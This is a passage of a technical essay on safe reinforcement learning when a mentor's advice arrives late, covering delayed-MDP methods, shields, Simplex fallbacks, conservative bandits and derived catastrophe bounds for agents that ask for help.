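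The number of augmented states is |S|·|A|^τ, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and τ the delay in steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, there are 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 augmented states. A delay of 10 steps gives about 105 million, and 15 steps about 107 billion. In *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) prove that turning some problems into ordinary processes requires this exponential growth. They also prove that planning under delay is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

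An action can also take effect late. The agent then sees the present state but chooses an action for τ steps later. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) shows how to reduce processes with delays of both kinds to ordinary ones with more states, whether the delays are constant or random. When the delay is constant, the two problems are equivalent, because in both cases τ actions lie between the state the agent knows and the state in which its next action takes effect. The two delays also add up, as *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. A robot with images two steps old and commands that take three steps to take effect has the same problem as one with images five steps old. For a mentor, the relevant delay is the total time for the question to arrive, the mentor to think and the answer to come back.

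In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) point out that when delays are random, an agent can tell from a time stamp how old an observation is, but can't know when it chooses an action how long that action will take to arrive. Similarly, a mentor can see how old a question is, but not how long the answer will take to reach the agent.

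### Simulating forward to the present

Walsh and colleagues avoid the huge table of augmented states by estimating the present state. Their method, Model Based Simulation, works in three steps:

1. It replaces the random world with a deterministic one in which every action has its most likely result, or its average result if states are continuous.
2. It finds the best policy for that world as if there were no delay.
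3. It starts from the old state, runs through the actions taken since, and takes the action that the policy recommends for the state it reaches.

If the world really is deterministic and has finitely many states, this gives the optimal policy in reasonable time for any delay. If each action has its most likely result with probability at least 1 − δ, the values that the method calculates are off by at most

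$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R_max is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can be worth more than 100. The error is then at most about 1 if δ is 0.0001, but 99 if δ is 0.01, so the bound is informative only for worlds with very little randomness.

In tests, the method tolerated more randomness than that. In a small maze where actions went wrong 30% of the time, it did about as well as a learner that planned with augmented states. It also kept working at delays of up to 10 steps, whereas planning with augmented states became too slow beyond 5.

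In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) ask whether an agent needs to store its past actions. They prove that a stationary policy, which always responds to the same observed state in the same way, can fall short of the best possible reward. Suppose a robot is one step from its charging dock and its commands take effect one step late. Its next command should be "stay" if "forward" is pending and "forward" if "stay" is pending, but it observes the same position in both cases. Derman and colleagues conclude that a non-stationary policy, whose rule can change from step to step, is enough. This is true in a deterministic world, because the time alone determines which commands are pending.

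The conclusion seems to need a qualification when transitions are random. Suppose a light appears on the left or the right at random and switches sides by the next step with probability 0.1. The agent's commands again take effect one step late. The agent earns 1 if its first command points at the light when the command takes effect, and another 1 if its second command repeats the first. An agent that remembers its pending command points twice to where the light first appeared and earns 1.9 on average. An agent that knows only the time and the light's latest position earns at most 1.8 on average, because it can't tell whether the light has switched sides since its first command.

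Delayed-Q, the algorithm that Derman and colleagues tested, learns a model of single steps, runs it forward through the pending actions, and chooses an action for the state it predicts. With delays of up to 25 steps, it outperformed both a learner that ignored the delay and one that used augmented states in 39 of 42 experiments on mazes, balancing tasks and Atari games. The augmented learner ran out of memory in the maze at delays above 15 steps. The Atari results are somewhat favorable to Delayed-Q because it made its predictions there with the game simulator itself instead of a learned model. An agent trained with a delay of 10 steps could also handle delays from 5 to 15, since a model of single steps can be run for any number of them.

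### When randomness defeats the prediction

Derman and colleagues use a very simple world to show how delay and randomness interact. It has two states and switches between them with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does. One action earns 1 in the first state, the other earns 1 in the second, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The agent does best by taking the right action for the state that is most likely by the time the action takes effect. It then earns the reward in a share of steps equal to

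$$\frac{1+(2p-1)^{\tau}}{2}$$

| Delay (τ) | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 5 steps | 99.5% | 95% | 66% |
| 25 steps | 98% | 80% | 50% |
| 100 steps | 91% | 57% | 50% |

Guessing would earn 50%. No algorithm can recover what is lost here, because the old state no longer provides much information about the present one.

Other losses come from reducing the belief to a single state. Derman and colleagues describe an object that drifts at random but tends to keep moving in the same direction. After a long delay, it is probably far to the left or far to the right. An agent that plans for the average of these positions will choose badly, because the object is almost certainly not in the middle.

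The most likely state can be just as misleading when safety is at stake. Suppose the road ahead is clear with probability 95% and has a pedestrian on it with probability 5%. Driving on earns a reward of 1 if the road is clear and −1,000 if it isn't, while stopping earns 0. An agent that plans for the most likely state drives on, even though the expected reward for doing so is about −49. If it averaged over its belief instead, it would stop.

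*Blind Decision Making* (2020) takes the second approach, choosing the action with the highest average value over the possible present states. The values come from a policy that always sees the present state, so they overestimate how well the agent will be able to correct itself later. In *Control in Stochastic Environment with Delays*, Yao, Florescu and Lee also simulate random outcomes instead of a single deterministic path, which lets the designer make the agent averse to risk.

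### Learning under delay

An agent learning with delays again faces the large number of augmented states, but it does not have to try every one, because their transitions follow from the ordinary one-step transitions and the delays. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) uses this structure to show that efficient exploration remains possible.

The structure also makes old data more useful. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, recorded the delays between a computer and a flying robot over WiFi, and defined an augmented state that includes the delays themselves. Their algorithm, DCAC, uses the fact that an action cannot affect what the agent observes until the delay has passed. In a short enough stretch of old data, the learner can therefore replace the pending actions with those its current policy would choose.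 The recorded observations and rewards remain valid, so it can learn from the stretch as if the current policy had produced it. In simulated walking and running tasks with delays, DCAC did better than the standard algorithm SAC with the same augmented state. Without the pending actions in its state, SAC performed almost at random.

Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, train a delayed learner to imitate an expert that sees the present state. During training, the learner gets the old state and the actions since, together with the action the expert chooses now. If the world and the expert are smooth enough, the delayed policy that imitates the expert perfectly falls short of it by at most

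$$\frac{2\,\tau\,L_T\,L_Q\,L_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

L_T limits how far the state moves in one step. L_π measures how sharply the expert's behaviour changes between nearby states, and L_Q measures how strongly the choice of action affects long-run reward. Doubling the delay doubles the bound, and an expert that reacts abruptly is harder to follow. In a problem like Heaven or Hell, L_Q is so large that the bound is useless. A second bound depends on the spread of possible present states instead of the delay, and is zero if the environment is deterministic. Liotet and colleagues show that for some problems no delayed policy can improve on this second bound by more than a constant factor.

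The method, DIDA, was tested with a delay of five steps on a pendulum and four simulated robots. It almost reached its final performance within 250,000 steps on the pendulum and half a million on the robots, counting the steps used to train the expert. It generally learned faster than the other delayed algorithms, but on two of the robots it remained much worse than the expert. One reason may be that each run began with random actions, which left one robot upside down before the learner took control.

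Imitating an expert with better information can also be unsafe. In the pedestrian example, an expert that sees the road drives on 95% of the time and stops 5% of the time. A learner that can't see the road and copies these frequencies stops at random, so it drives on in 95% of the cases with a pedestrian. The learner should always stop, but the expert never demonstrates stopping out of uncertainty because it can see the road. The same problem would arise for an agent that learned from a mentor with a faster connection.

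Most newer methods try to handle delays that vary or are unknown in advance. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the agent learn how long each kind of effect takes, and tests this in two grid-based games with random delays of up to 4 or 8 steps, and in a simplified version with delays of up to 30. The method assumes that the agent can observe every relevant cause, which is realistic in a game but rarely on a street. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys the field and describes a recent method that updates the agent's belief even when observations arrive out of order.

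Alves Neto recommends augmented states for short, fixed delays, prediction for long but regular ones, and training on a wide range of delays for irregular ones. He says only methods with explicit safety constraints offer strong guarantees, and even those can fail under delay. One common type, the safety filter, replaces a dangerous action with the nearest safe one, but it may check the action against the wrong situation if it receives an outdated state. Learning with delays also has no standard benchmark, so the scores above come from different tasks and are hard to compare.

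### Advice for a state that has passed

Unlike the agents above, an agent with a slow mentor has the advantage of knowing the present state. Only the mentor's answer is out of date, because the mentor answers for the state at step t and the agent receives the answer in the state at step t + τ.

If the agent carries out a late answer, it takes an action chosen for an earlier state. Learners that ignore delay do the same, and Walsh and colleagues found that their performance depends on how much the state changes during the delay. One such learner did almost as well as forward simulation at driving a car up a steep hill, because each action changes the car's position and speed only slightly. In the maze, even the best of these learners did worse than random behaviour at longer delays.

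To give better advice, the mentor needs an augmented state too, consisting of the state in the query and the actions the agent will take before the answer arrives. The agent hasn't taken those actions when it asks, so it has to commit to a fallback policy and tell the mentor what it is. This commitment also reduces the number of cases to consider. With 100 states and one fixed sequence of actions for a delay of 5 steps, there are 100 cases instead of 102,400. If the answer can take anywhere from 1 to 5 steps, there are 500.

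When the answer arrives, the agent can compare its current state with the one the answer was meant for. If the two differ too much, the agent should act as if no answer had arrived, but keep the answer as a label for the earlier state.

### Three remedies for stale advice

The agent can ask about the state it expects to be in when the answer arrives, as in forward simulation. This requires no more work from the mentor than an ordinary query, but the agent must be able to predict both the delay and the state. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes, the expected one has probability 0.9, and every sequence of outcomes leads to a different state. A prediction five steps ahead is then right only 59% of the time. If the expected outcome has probability 0.99, the prediction is right 95% of the time.

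Alternatively, the agent can ask for a conditional plan, such as "cross if the road is still clear, otherwise stay where you are". In the example, 2⁵ = 32 states are possible after five steps. A plan for the expected sequence and the five sequences with a single surprise has only six entries but covers 92% of cases. A plan with all 32 entries would cover every case, but a human mentor might need so long to write it that the delay would grow.

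A plan can also specify different actions for different arrival times. In Wikman and colleagues' system, a remote agent sends a robot a table of actions in which each row is for a different arrival time. The robot measures the delay with its own clock, picks the matching row, and follows it step by step until a newer message comes. It discards a message that arrives after the last row's time or after a newer message. If it reaches the end of a row, it repeats the last action, so that action should be one the robot can safely continue.

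Earlier methods typically hold back every action until the longest possible delay has passed. Wikman and colleagues compared their method with these and others on simulated walking and running tasks, using both artificial delays and delays recorded over WiFi. Their method earned more reward on every benchmark except one, where the difference was within the standard deviation. The rows cover different arrival times but not different events, so a mentor would still need separate plans for a clear road and a blocked one.

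The agent can also stay in the same state until the answer comes. Walsh and colleagues tested an agent that waits τ steps before each move, so its latest observation describes the current state. This agent needs no predictions, but with a delay of 5 steps, a path of 20 moves takes 120 steps. It did well in the deterministic maze, though not optimally. In a world where every step in a puddle is penalized, it did badly at long delays because it also waited in the puddles. It couldn't attempt the steep hill because a car on a slope keeps moving while the agent waits.

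An agent with a mentor has to wait only when it needs guidance. If it needs guidance 2,000 times in a million steps and each answer takes 100 steps, it spends a fifth of the run waiting. Waiting keeps the delay from affecting whether the answer is right, provided nothing else in the surroundings changes and the delay does not exceed the safe waiting time.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost | When it fails |
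|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the predicted state | A known delay and a predictable world | Little extra work | Something unexpected happens before the answer arrives |
| Ask for a conditional plan | A manageable list of possible situations | More work for the mentor | The situation is not on the list |
| Hold the state still | A safe place to wait | τ steps per query | The surroundings change, or waiting becomes unsafe |

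Holding still is usually the best choice when the agent can do so safely, because the other two remedies depend on predictions, which are least reliable in the unfamiliar states where the agent asks for guidance. If the agent can't stop completely, slowing down helps with both remedies because less can happen before the answer arrives. During a five-second wait, a car that slows from 20 metres per second to 2 covers 10 metres instead of 100, and a mentor can plan for 10 metres of road much more easily.

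## Policies an agent can follow safely without an answer

A fallback policy is safe from a given state if the agent can start it in time and it keeps the agent out of catastrophe for as long as the agent needs it. Holding still is one possible fallback, and it is safe for a warehouse robot that can stop in an empty aisle and stay there all night. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle, which is safe only while the fuel lasts.

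A fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it still works. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so braking is a safe fallback 60 metres from the wall but not 30 metres from it. If the vehicle checks its position every half second, it travels 10 metres between checks, so it has to brake if it is less than 50 metres away at a check.

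### Switching to a simpler controller

Control engineers use fallbacks to get good performance from software that is too complex to verify. As Crenshaw (2008) explains, Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a system, known as the Simplex architecture, that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple checker checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or a timer runs out first, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a person could take the fast program's place. The same arrangement would work for a mentor who sometimes misses the deadline, if the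 system could check the mentor's answers.

Control commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to carry out a command if the simple controller could still keep the resulting state stable, and to reject it otherwise. In the wall example, the system accepts any command from the complex controller until the vehicle has to brake.

The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers of this kind. The normal one is complex software written for that aircraft, while the secondary one is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple secondary controller or stop it from running on time.

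### Computing the safe actions in advance

In a Simplex system, engineers have to supply the simple controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) instead describes how to compute which actions are safe. The computation uses a rule the agent must never break and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of every way the environment might respond to each action.

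The computation allows for the worst possible response from the environment. It starts with a list of all states that satisfy the rule and removes any state where no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. It repeats this until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the agent can obey the rule forever. The resulting program, called a shield, blocks any action that might lead out of these states.

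In one example, a shield must keep a 100-litre water tank from overflowing or running dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second drains out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the agent could close it again.

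A shield works from the learner's first step, however bad the learner is, because it depends only on the rule and the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues compare it to a teacher who steps in only when necessary. Unlike a human mentor, a shield is always available. But it protects only against hazards that its designers have described, and its guarantee no longer holds if something happens that the abstraction rules out. A shield that corrects actions after the learner chooses them must also stay on after training, because the learner may still choose unsafe actions that the shield has always replaced.

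Ordinary shields also account for every outcome in the abstraction, however unlikely. Other research, including *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), instead aims to limit the probability of breaking the rule.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety as the ability to return. They point out that a novice flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if the motor is switched off. Their agent may explore only if it could get home with at least a set probability, such as 98%, when recalled at a random moment. Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check.

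A way back must exist, and the agent must be able to find it. Suppose the agent knows that the way home from some state is either up or left, with equal probability, and that it can't undo a wrong turn. This is the Heaven or Hell problem on the return journey, and the agent should not enter that state. Entering would be safe if a mentor were still available to tell the agent which way to turn when it wanted to go home.

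Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. When it ignored safety, it soon got stuck in a crater, where it could learn nothing new. At a safety level of 98%, which allows a 2% chance that the rover cannot return, it reduced the uncertainty of its map more than twice as much as when it ignored safety. At 70%, the reduction was about eleven times as large. However, a safety level of 100% was impossible on this terrain.

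*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires that the agent have a way back, but it needs less computation. The agent explores outward from states known to be safe, and each action is assumed to have a fixed result.

### The rule behind these methods

All three approaches let the agent take a risky step only if the fallback will still work afterwards. If R is the recoverable region, the agent may take action a_t in state s_t only if

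$$P(s_{t+1}\in R \mid s_t,a_t)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Shields set ε to zero. Moldovan and Abbeel limit the risk of the whole trip instead of each step.

| Approach | Fallback | Source of the recoverable region |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A simple, verified controller | Engineers' analysis of that controller |
| Shielding | Any action the shield still allows | A computation on the abstraction |
| Exploration with a way back | A route home | The agent's beliefs, updated as it explores |

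If ε is zero, an agent that starts in R always has a working fallback, because every step keeps it in R. If ε is above zero, the risk of leaving R adds up over the run. A fallback that works only for a limited time must also last until the mentor's answer arrives.

### Exploring with a safe baseline

Other methods require less knowledge of how the world works but need a baseline with acceptable results. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their learner therefore builds up a budget:

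$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

Here μ_0 is the average reward of the default action, μ_{I_s} is the average reward of the action taken at step s, and α is the share the company can afford to lose. The budget must never fall below zero. If μ_0 is 0.5 and α is 0.1, each step with the default action adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying an action that earns nothing subtracts 0.45, so nine default steps offset one such trial. At each step, the learner takes the action UCB would choose, provided that the budget would stay at or above zero even on a cautious estimate. Otherwise it takes the default action.

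The constraint adds a term of order K/(αμ_0) to the usual regret of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms. With ten alternatives and a million steps, the usual regret is about 3,200 and the constraint adds about 200. A learner that saved up its whole budget before exploring would have a regret of about 63,000, which is 20 times the usual amount. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reduce the added term by more than a logarithmic factor.

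A budget lets past earnings offset lost revenue, but past earnings cannot make up for a catastrophe. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) therefore applies the limit to the expected reward at every step. The learner explores by blending the baseline action with a small random one. If the baseline earns 0.5 and α is 0.1, the learner may give up at most 0.05 in expected reward. If a random action could earn as little as −1, it could lose 1.5 relative to the baseline, so the random part may make up at most 3.3% of the blend. Blending is possible for a speed or a dose, but not for a choice between left and right. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same rule to a network of learners and assumes that they know the baseline's reward, for instance from historical data.

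If actions affect later states, it is less obvious what to compare with the baseline. One option in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is to compare the long-run average rewards of whole policies.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent must keep a cost below a limit while it earns reward. Liaw and Plaut discuss two papers, Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024), in which the agent in such a process also has a known safe policy. This policy must keep the cost below the limit by a known margin, called slack.

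The agent uses the slack, the gap between the cost limit and the safe policy's expected cost, to explore. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.10 per episode, the safe policy costs 0.06, and an untested policy costs at most 1. The agent can then choose the untested policy at random in about 4% of episodes and stay within the limit on average. If the slack shrinks from 0.04 to 0.004, the share falls to about 0.4%, and with no slack the agent can't explore this way. Liaw and Plaut note that the regret bounds in this literature typically depend inversely on the slack, so they get worse as it shrinks.

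This approach is of little use against catastrophe. If the probability of a catastrophe is limited to one in a million per episode, the slack is also at most one in a million. The agent could still try a policy that might be fatal in at most about one episode in a million, and even that risk is too high if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

### Learning when to abstain

In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees an input of n numbers at each step and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

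If committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, then committing at distance d from the origin can lose at most Ld. Abstaining doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Regret compares the agent's reward at each step with that of the better choice, committing or abstaining.

Their first theorem shows that the agent must look at an input before deciding whether to explore. Suppose that committing on an input at distance d earns 1 − Ld, and that distant inputs are so common that the average distance is infinite, as it is for the Cauchy distribution. A single commitment without looking at the input then has an infinite expected loss, which no later success can offset. Standard bandit algorithms incur this loss because they begin by trying every action once. Waiting a fixed number of steps before committing doesn't help.

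The other theorem shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. In one world, committing always earns 1, and in another it always loses 999. An agent that commits even once loses 999 in the bad world, and one that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the good world. If the distance grows with the length of the run in this way, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The agent can avoid disaster by always abstaining, but it never learns whether it needed to. Even a slow mentor would solve the problem, as in Heaven or Hell with a safe place to wait.

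If most inputs are closer than this, the agent can learn by itself. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). It then works as follows:

1. If the input lies outside the trusted region, the agent abstains.
2. If it lies in a cube where past rewards show, with high confidence, that committing always loses, the agent abstains.
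3. Otherwise it commits and records the reward for that cube.

For a million steps, the radius is about 13.8, and with n = 1 each cube is an interval of length 0.01. Within the trusted region, the agent commits in every new cube it encounters. Each commitment can lose up to about 13.8L, which Liaw and Plaut regard as bad but not catastrophic. The region grows with T, so an agent with a longer planned run tries less familiar inputs. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given error stops counting as catastrophic in their model once T is large enough. That may be reasonable for financial losses, but it isn't for deaths. In the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, the bound on added risk falls as T grows.

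The expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot P(\lVert x\rVert\ge \ln T)$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining outside the trusted region. With a million steps and inputs from a standard Cauchy distribution, about 4.6% of inputs lie outside. With a normal distribution of variance 5, practically none do. For any fixed distribution, this share goes to zero as T grows, so the regret is sublinear.

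The rest of the bound depends heavily on n. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. If L + σ² is 1, and leaving out constant factors and the inputs outside the trusted region, the bound behaves as follows:

| Numbers in each input (n) | Average regret over a million steps, without the logarithms | Steps before the bound with logarithms falls below T |
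|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 24 million |
| 2 | 3% | 10^20 |
| 5 | 14% | 10^99 |
| 10 | 32% | 10^390 |

The algorithm does better in simulations than the bound suggests, at least for n = 1. Liaw and Plaut simulated runs of up to 500,000 steps with normal and Cauchy inputs. In some runs committing always earned 1, and in others it earned 1 − |x|, so it was worthwhile only when |x| was less than 1. Their algorithm did well in all four combinations of input distribution and payoff. A standard UCB-based algorithm for this kind of problem did well in three but failed badly when distant inputs were both common and harmful.

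The agent has to know L, σ and T. The inputs must also be independent draws from one distribution, which rules out an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

### When doing nothing is not safe

The main objection to these guarantees is that they often assume an idle action that is safe everywhere and forever, and few real systems have one. An aircraft in flight, a ventilator and a car on a motorway all lack one. Even where one machine can safely stop, many stopping at once may cause harm.

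A fallback can actively control the system. For example, the 777's secondary controller flies the aircraft, and the shield for the water tank opens the valve when the level gets too low. But engineers have to design and verify such a fallback for each system.

A fallback can also be temporary. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) designed a controller for physical systems that restart their entire computer after a fault. It keeps the system in a safe region as long as it can update the motors or valves at least once after each restart. This works because engineers can find out in advance how long a restart takes, but they usually can't find out how long a busy mentor will take to answer.

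The agent can also stay where its fallback works, like a novice pilot who keeps the helicopter low. Moldovan and Abbeel's method can require that the agent be able to return within a set number of steps, which would suit a helicopter with limited fuel. Staying where the fallback works limits what the agent can do. For example, a helicopter that never rises above two metres can't survey a forest.

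These replies mostly depend on knowing how the system behaves, and that knowledge is least reliable in unfamiliar states. The problem is smaller if the fallback doesn't depend on whatever is unfamiliar. A car that can't tell whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a child can still calculate its stopping distance from its speed, its brakes and the road surface. If the unfamiliar thing is ice on the road, that calculation may be wrong.

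## How catastrophe bounds change when the answer is late

Two arXiv searches found no published bound that combines a mentor, irreversible errors and late answers, though so limited a search could easily have missed one. The nearest result was *Prudent-Banker*, which covers delays and safety relative to a baseline, but in adversarial bandits, where a wrong action does not change the options available later. On the practical side, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, delays in expert intervention "remain largely unaddressed in research".

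The bounds below are inferred from the lemmas of Plaut and colleagues, with added assumptions about the delay. They are not published theorems, and nobody has reviewed them. In the original proof, the total added risk is at most LεR, where R is the average number of wrong proposals. When an answer is late, the agent has nothing to copy in an unfamiliar state, and R can also rise because the agent learns later.

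The examples use a run of a million steps, with each state described by one number and with L and all other constants and logarithms set to 1. The familiarity threshold ε is then 0.001. The agent asks for guidance about 1,000 times and for labels about 31,600 times, and it makes about 32 wrong proposals. The total added risk is at most about 0.03, or 0.47 with the logarithm and the term for σ included.

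### When the agent must act at once

Suppose an agent comes to 100 Heaven or Hell forks in turn, and the right choice at one gives no clue to the others. The agent has to choose on arrival, so an answer that comes one step late is no more useful than no answer. If the mentor answers in time with probability 0.99 and the agent otherwise tosses a coin, it gets through each fork with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. Its chance of surviving the whole run is 0.995^100, or about 61%. To raise it to 99%, the mentor would have to answer in time at 99.98% of the forks.

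The assumptions of Plaut and colleagues allow this example. Local generalization only requires forks with different answers to be at least 1/L apart, because a wrong action at a fork raises the risk from 0 to 1. Since every combination of answers is possible, the mentor's policy class must have a VC dimension of at least 100.

If the mentor's policy is simpler, the agent can do better than a coin toss by following its own proposal. Assume that labels still arrive promptly, that the mentor misses a share q of the queries for guidance, and that these absences have nothing to do with the situation. On average, the agent then takes a wrong action without an answer on at most qR steps, each of which could be fatal. The total added risk is at most

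$$(L\varepsilon+q)\,R$$

Because Lε is only 0.001, a mentor who misses one query in a thousand doubles the bound. If the mentor misses 1% of queries, the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.35. If every answer is late, it rises to 32. A bound above 1 gives no guarantee against a single fatal error. It still has some meaning where harm accumulates, because Plaut and colleagues also interpret the sum of added risks as the total amount of irreversible damage.

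For the bound to go to zero as T grows, q has to shrink faster than T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 1, q has to fall more than tenfold whenever the horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, so no fixed rate of missed answers is low enough for every horizon. The bound also holds only if the mentor's absences are unrelated to the agent's errors. In the worst case, the mentor misses exactly the queries where the agent's proposal is wrong, and 32 missed answers out of 1,000 are then enough to void the guarantee.

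The agent could instead copy its nearest stored answer, even if that answer is too far away to count as familiar. If L is 0.1 and the nearest answer is 0.5 away, local generalization limits the added risk to 5%. This makes an occasional missed answer less dangerous in a region the agent has partly explored, but early in a run there may be no stored answer near enough to help.

### Waiting where nothing changes

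Now suppose the agent can wait safely for any length of time. While it waits, its state doesn't change, it takes no risk and it earns nothing. The answer is still right when it arrives, so the agent makes the same decisions as it would with a prompt mentor, only later.

The cost is lost time. To bound it, imagine that the agent keeps going until it has made T real decisions. Its regret over those decisions is no larger than without delay, if for the moment labels still arrive promptly. Stopping the clock after T steps cuts off the last few decisions, one for each step spent waiting, and each is worth at most 1. If the agent asks for guidance U times on average, then

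$$\text{Regret}(T)\le \text{Regret}_0(T)+\tau U$$

where Regret₀ is the bound without delay. U is of order T^(n/(n+1)), so regret stays sublinear if τ grows more slowly than T^(1/(n+1)). In the example, a delay of 100 steps costs 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 steps, or 10% of the horizon.

An agent that also waited for its labels would wait about 32,600 times. At 100 steps each, that comes to 3.3 million steps, more than three times the horizon. It could tolerate only delays that grow more slowly than T^(1/(2n+2)). For a run of a million steps, these are the delays at which waiting would use up the whole horizon:

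| Numbers that describe a state (n) | Agent waits only for guidance | Agent waits for labels too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 steps | 32 steps |
| 2 | 100 steps | 10 steps |
| 5 | 10 steps | 3 steps |
| 10 | 4 steps | 2 steps |

The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* would be even more sensitive to delay. Its agent takes the mentor's action every time it asks, so it would have to wait for every answer. When n = 1, it asks about 100,000 times in a million steps, so a delay of 10 steps would use up the whole horizon. Separating guidance from labels therefore raises the tolerable delay a hundredfold in this example, although they were originally separated for a different reason.

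The table also shows that the result is narrow. For a state described by ten numbers, a delay of four steps is already too long, because the agent has to ask for guidance on more than a quarter of all steps.

### Labels that arrive while the agent works

An agent that waits only for guidance keeps acting before its labels arrive. Until a label arrives, the agent can repeat the mistake that the label would correct, which raises R and therefore the safety bound.

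One way to handle late labels, as with late feedback in general, is to run τ + 1 copies of the learner in turn. Each copy makes as many wrong proposals, R, as a single learner would with prompt labels, so the total is (τ + 1)R. A delay of 100 steps gives about 3,200 wrong proposals and a bound on added risk of 3.2. With the other settings unchanged, the bound goes to zero only if τ grows more slowly than T^(1/(2n+2)). The same limit applies to an agent that waits for every answer, so using copies removes the advantage of not waiting.

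The method is wasteful here because labels are rare. The agent requests one on about 3% of steps, so with a delay of 100 steps, only about three labels are outstanding at a time. The method nevertheless uses 101 copies that share nothing.

A single learner does better if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension d. A suitable learner then needs at most d corrections before it always agrees with the mentor. Before each correction, it makes T/k wrong proposals on average until one of them falls on a step with a label request, where k is the number of labels. It can then make up to τ more before that label arrives. After the label arrives, the learner updates and ignores any other labels it requested before the update. Therefore

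$$R\le d\left(\frac{T}{k}+\tau\right)$$

Delay now adds to the number of wrong proposals instead of multiplying it. With d = 1 and a delay of 100 steps, R is at most about 132 and the added risk is at most 0.13. The bound goes to zero as long as τ grows more slowly than T^(1/(n+1)), so late labels don't change the threshold for waiting.

Late labels also add about as much to the regret bound as waiting for guidance does. Plaut and colleagues bound regret by multiplying their bound on added risk by about T. Late labels raise the risk bound by 0.1, which adds 100,000 units of reward to the regret bound, and waiting adds another 100,000. With the original 32,000, the regret bound is about 232,000 out of a possible million.

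This argument doesn't cover classes that have only finite VC dimension, such as the braking rule with an adjustable distance. For these, the designer can keep the several copies but ask for more labels and use a smaller ε. Suppose n = 1 and the delay grows as T^0.4, just below the threshold of T^0.5. With T^0.9 labels and ε = T^(−0.55), the steps spent waiting grow as T^0.95, which is sublinear, and the added risk falls as T^(−0.05), ignoring logarithms. The threshold is therefore the same in principle, but the risk falls slowly, since T^(−0.05) is 0.5 for a million steps and 0.25 for a trillion.

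### A fallback that runs out

Plaut and colleagues imagine a human doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations. A surgical robot could pause during an operation, but not for long. Suppose it can safely wait w steps for an answer to any query, and the delay varies at random. Suppose also, as the worst case, that any answer arriving after w steps comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

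The risk over U queries for guidance is at most U times the risk for one. To keep the total below δ, it is enough that

$$P(\tau>w)\le\frac{\delta}{U}$$

This holds even if the delays of different queries are related. To keep the total risk at 1% over 1,000 queries, at most one answer in 100,000 can take longer than w.

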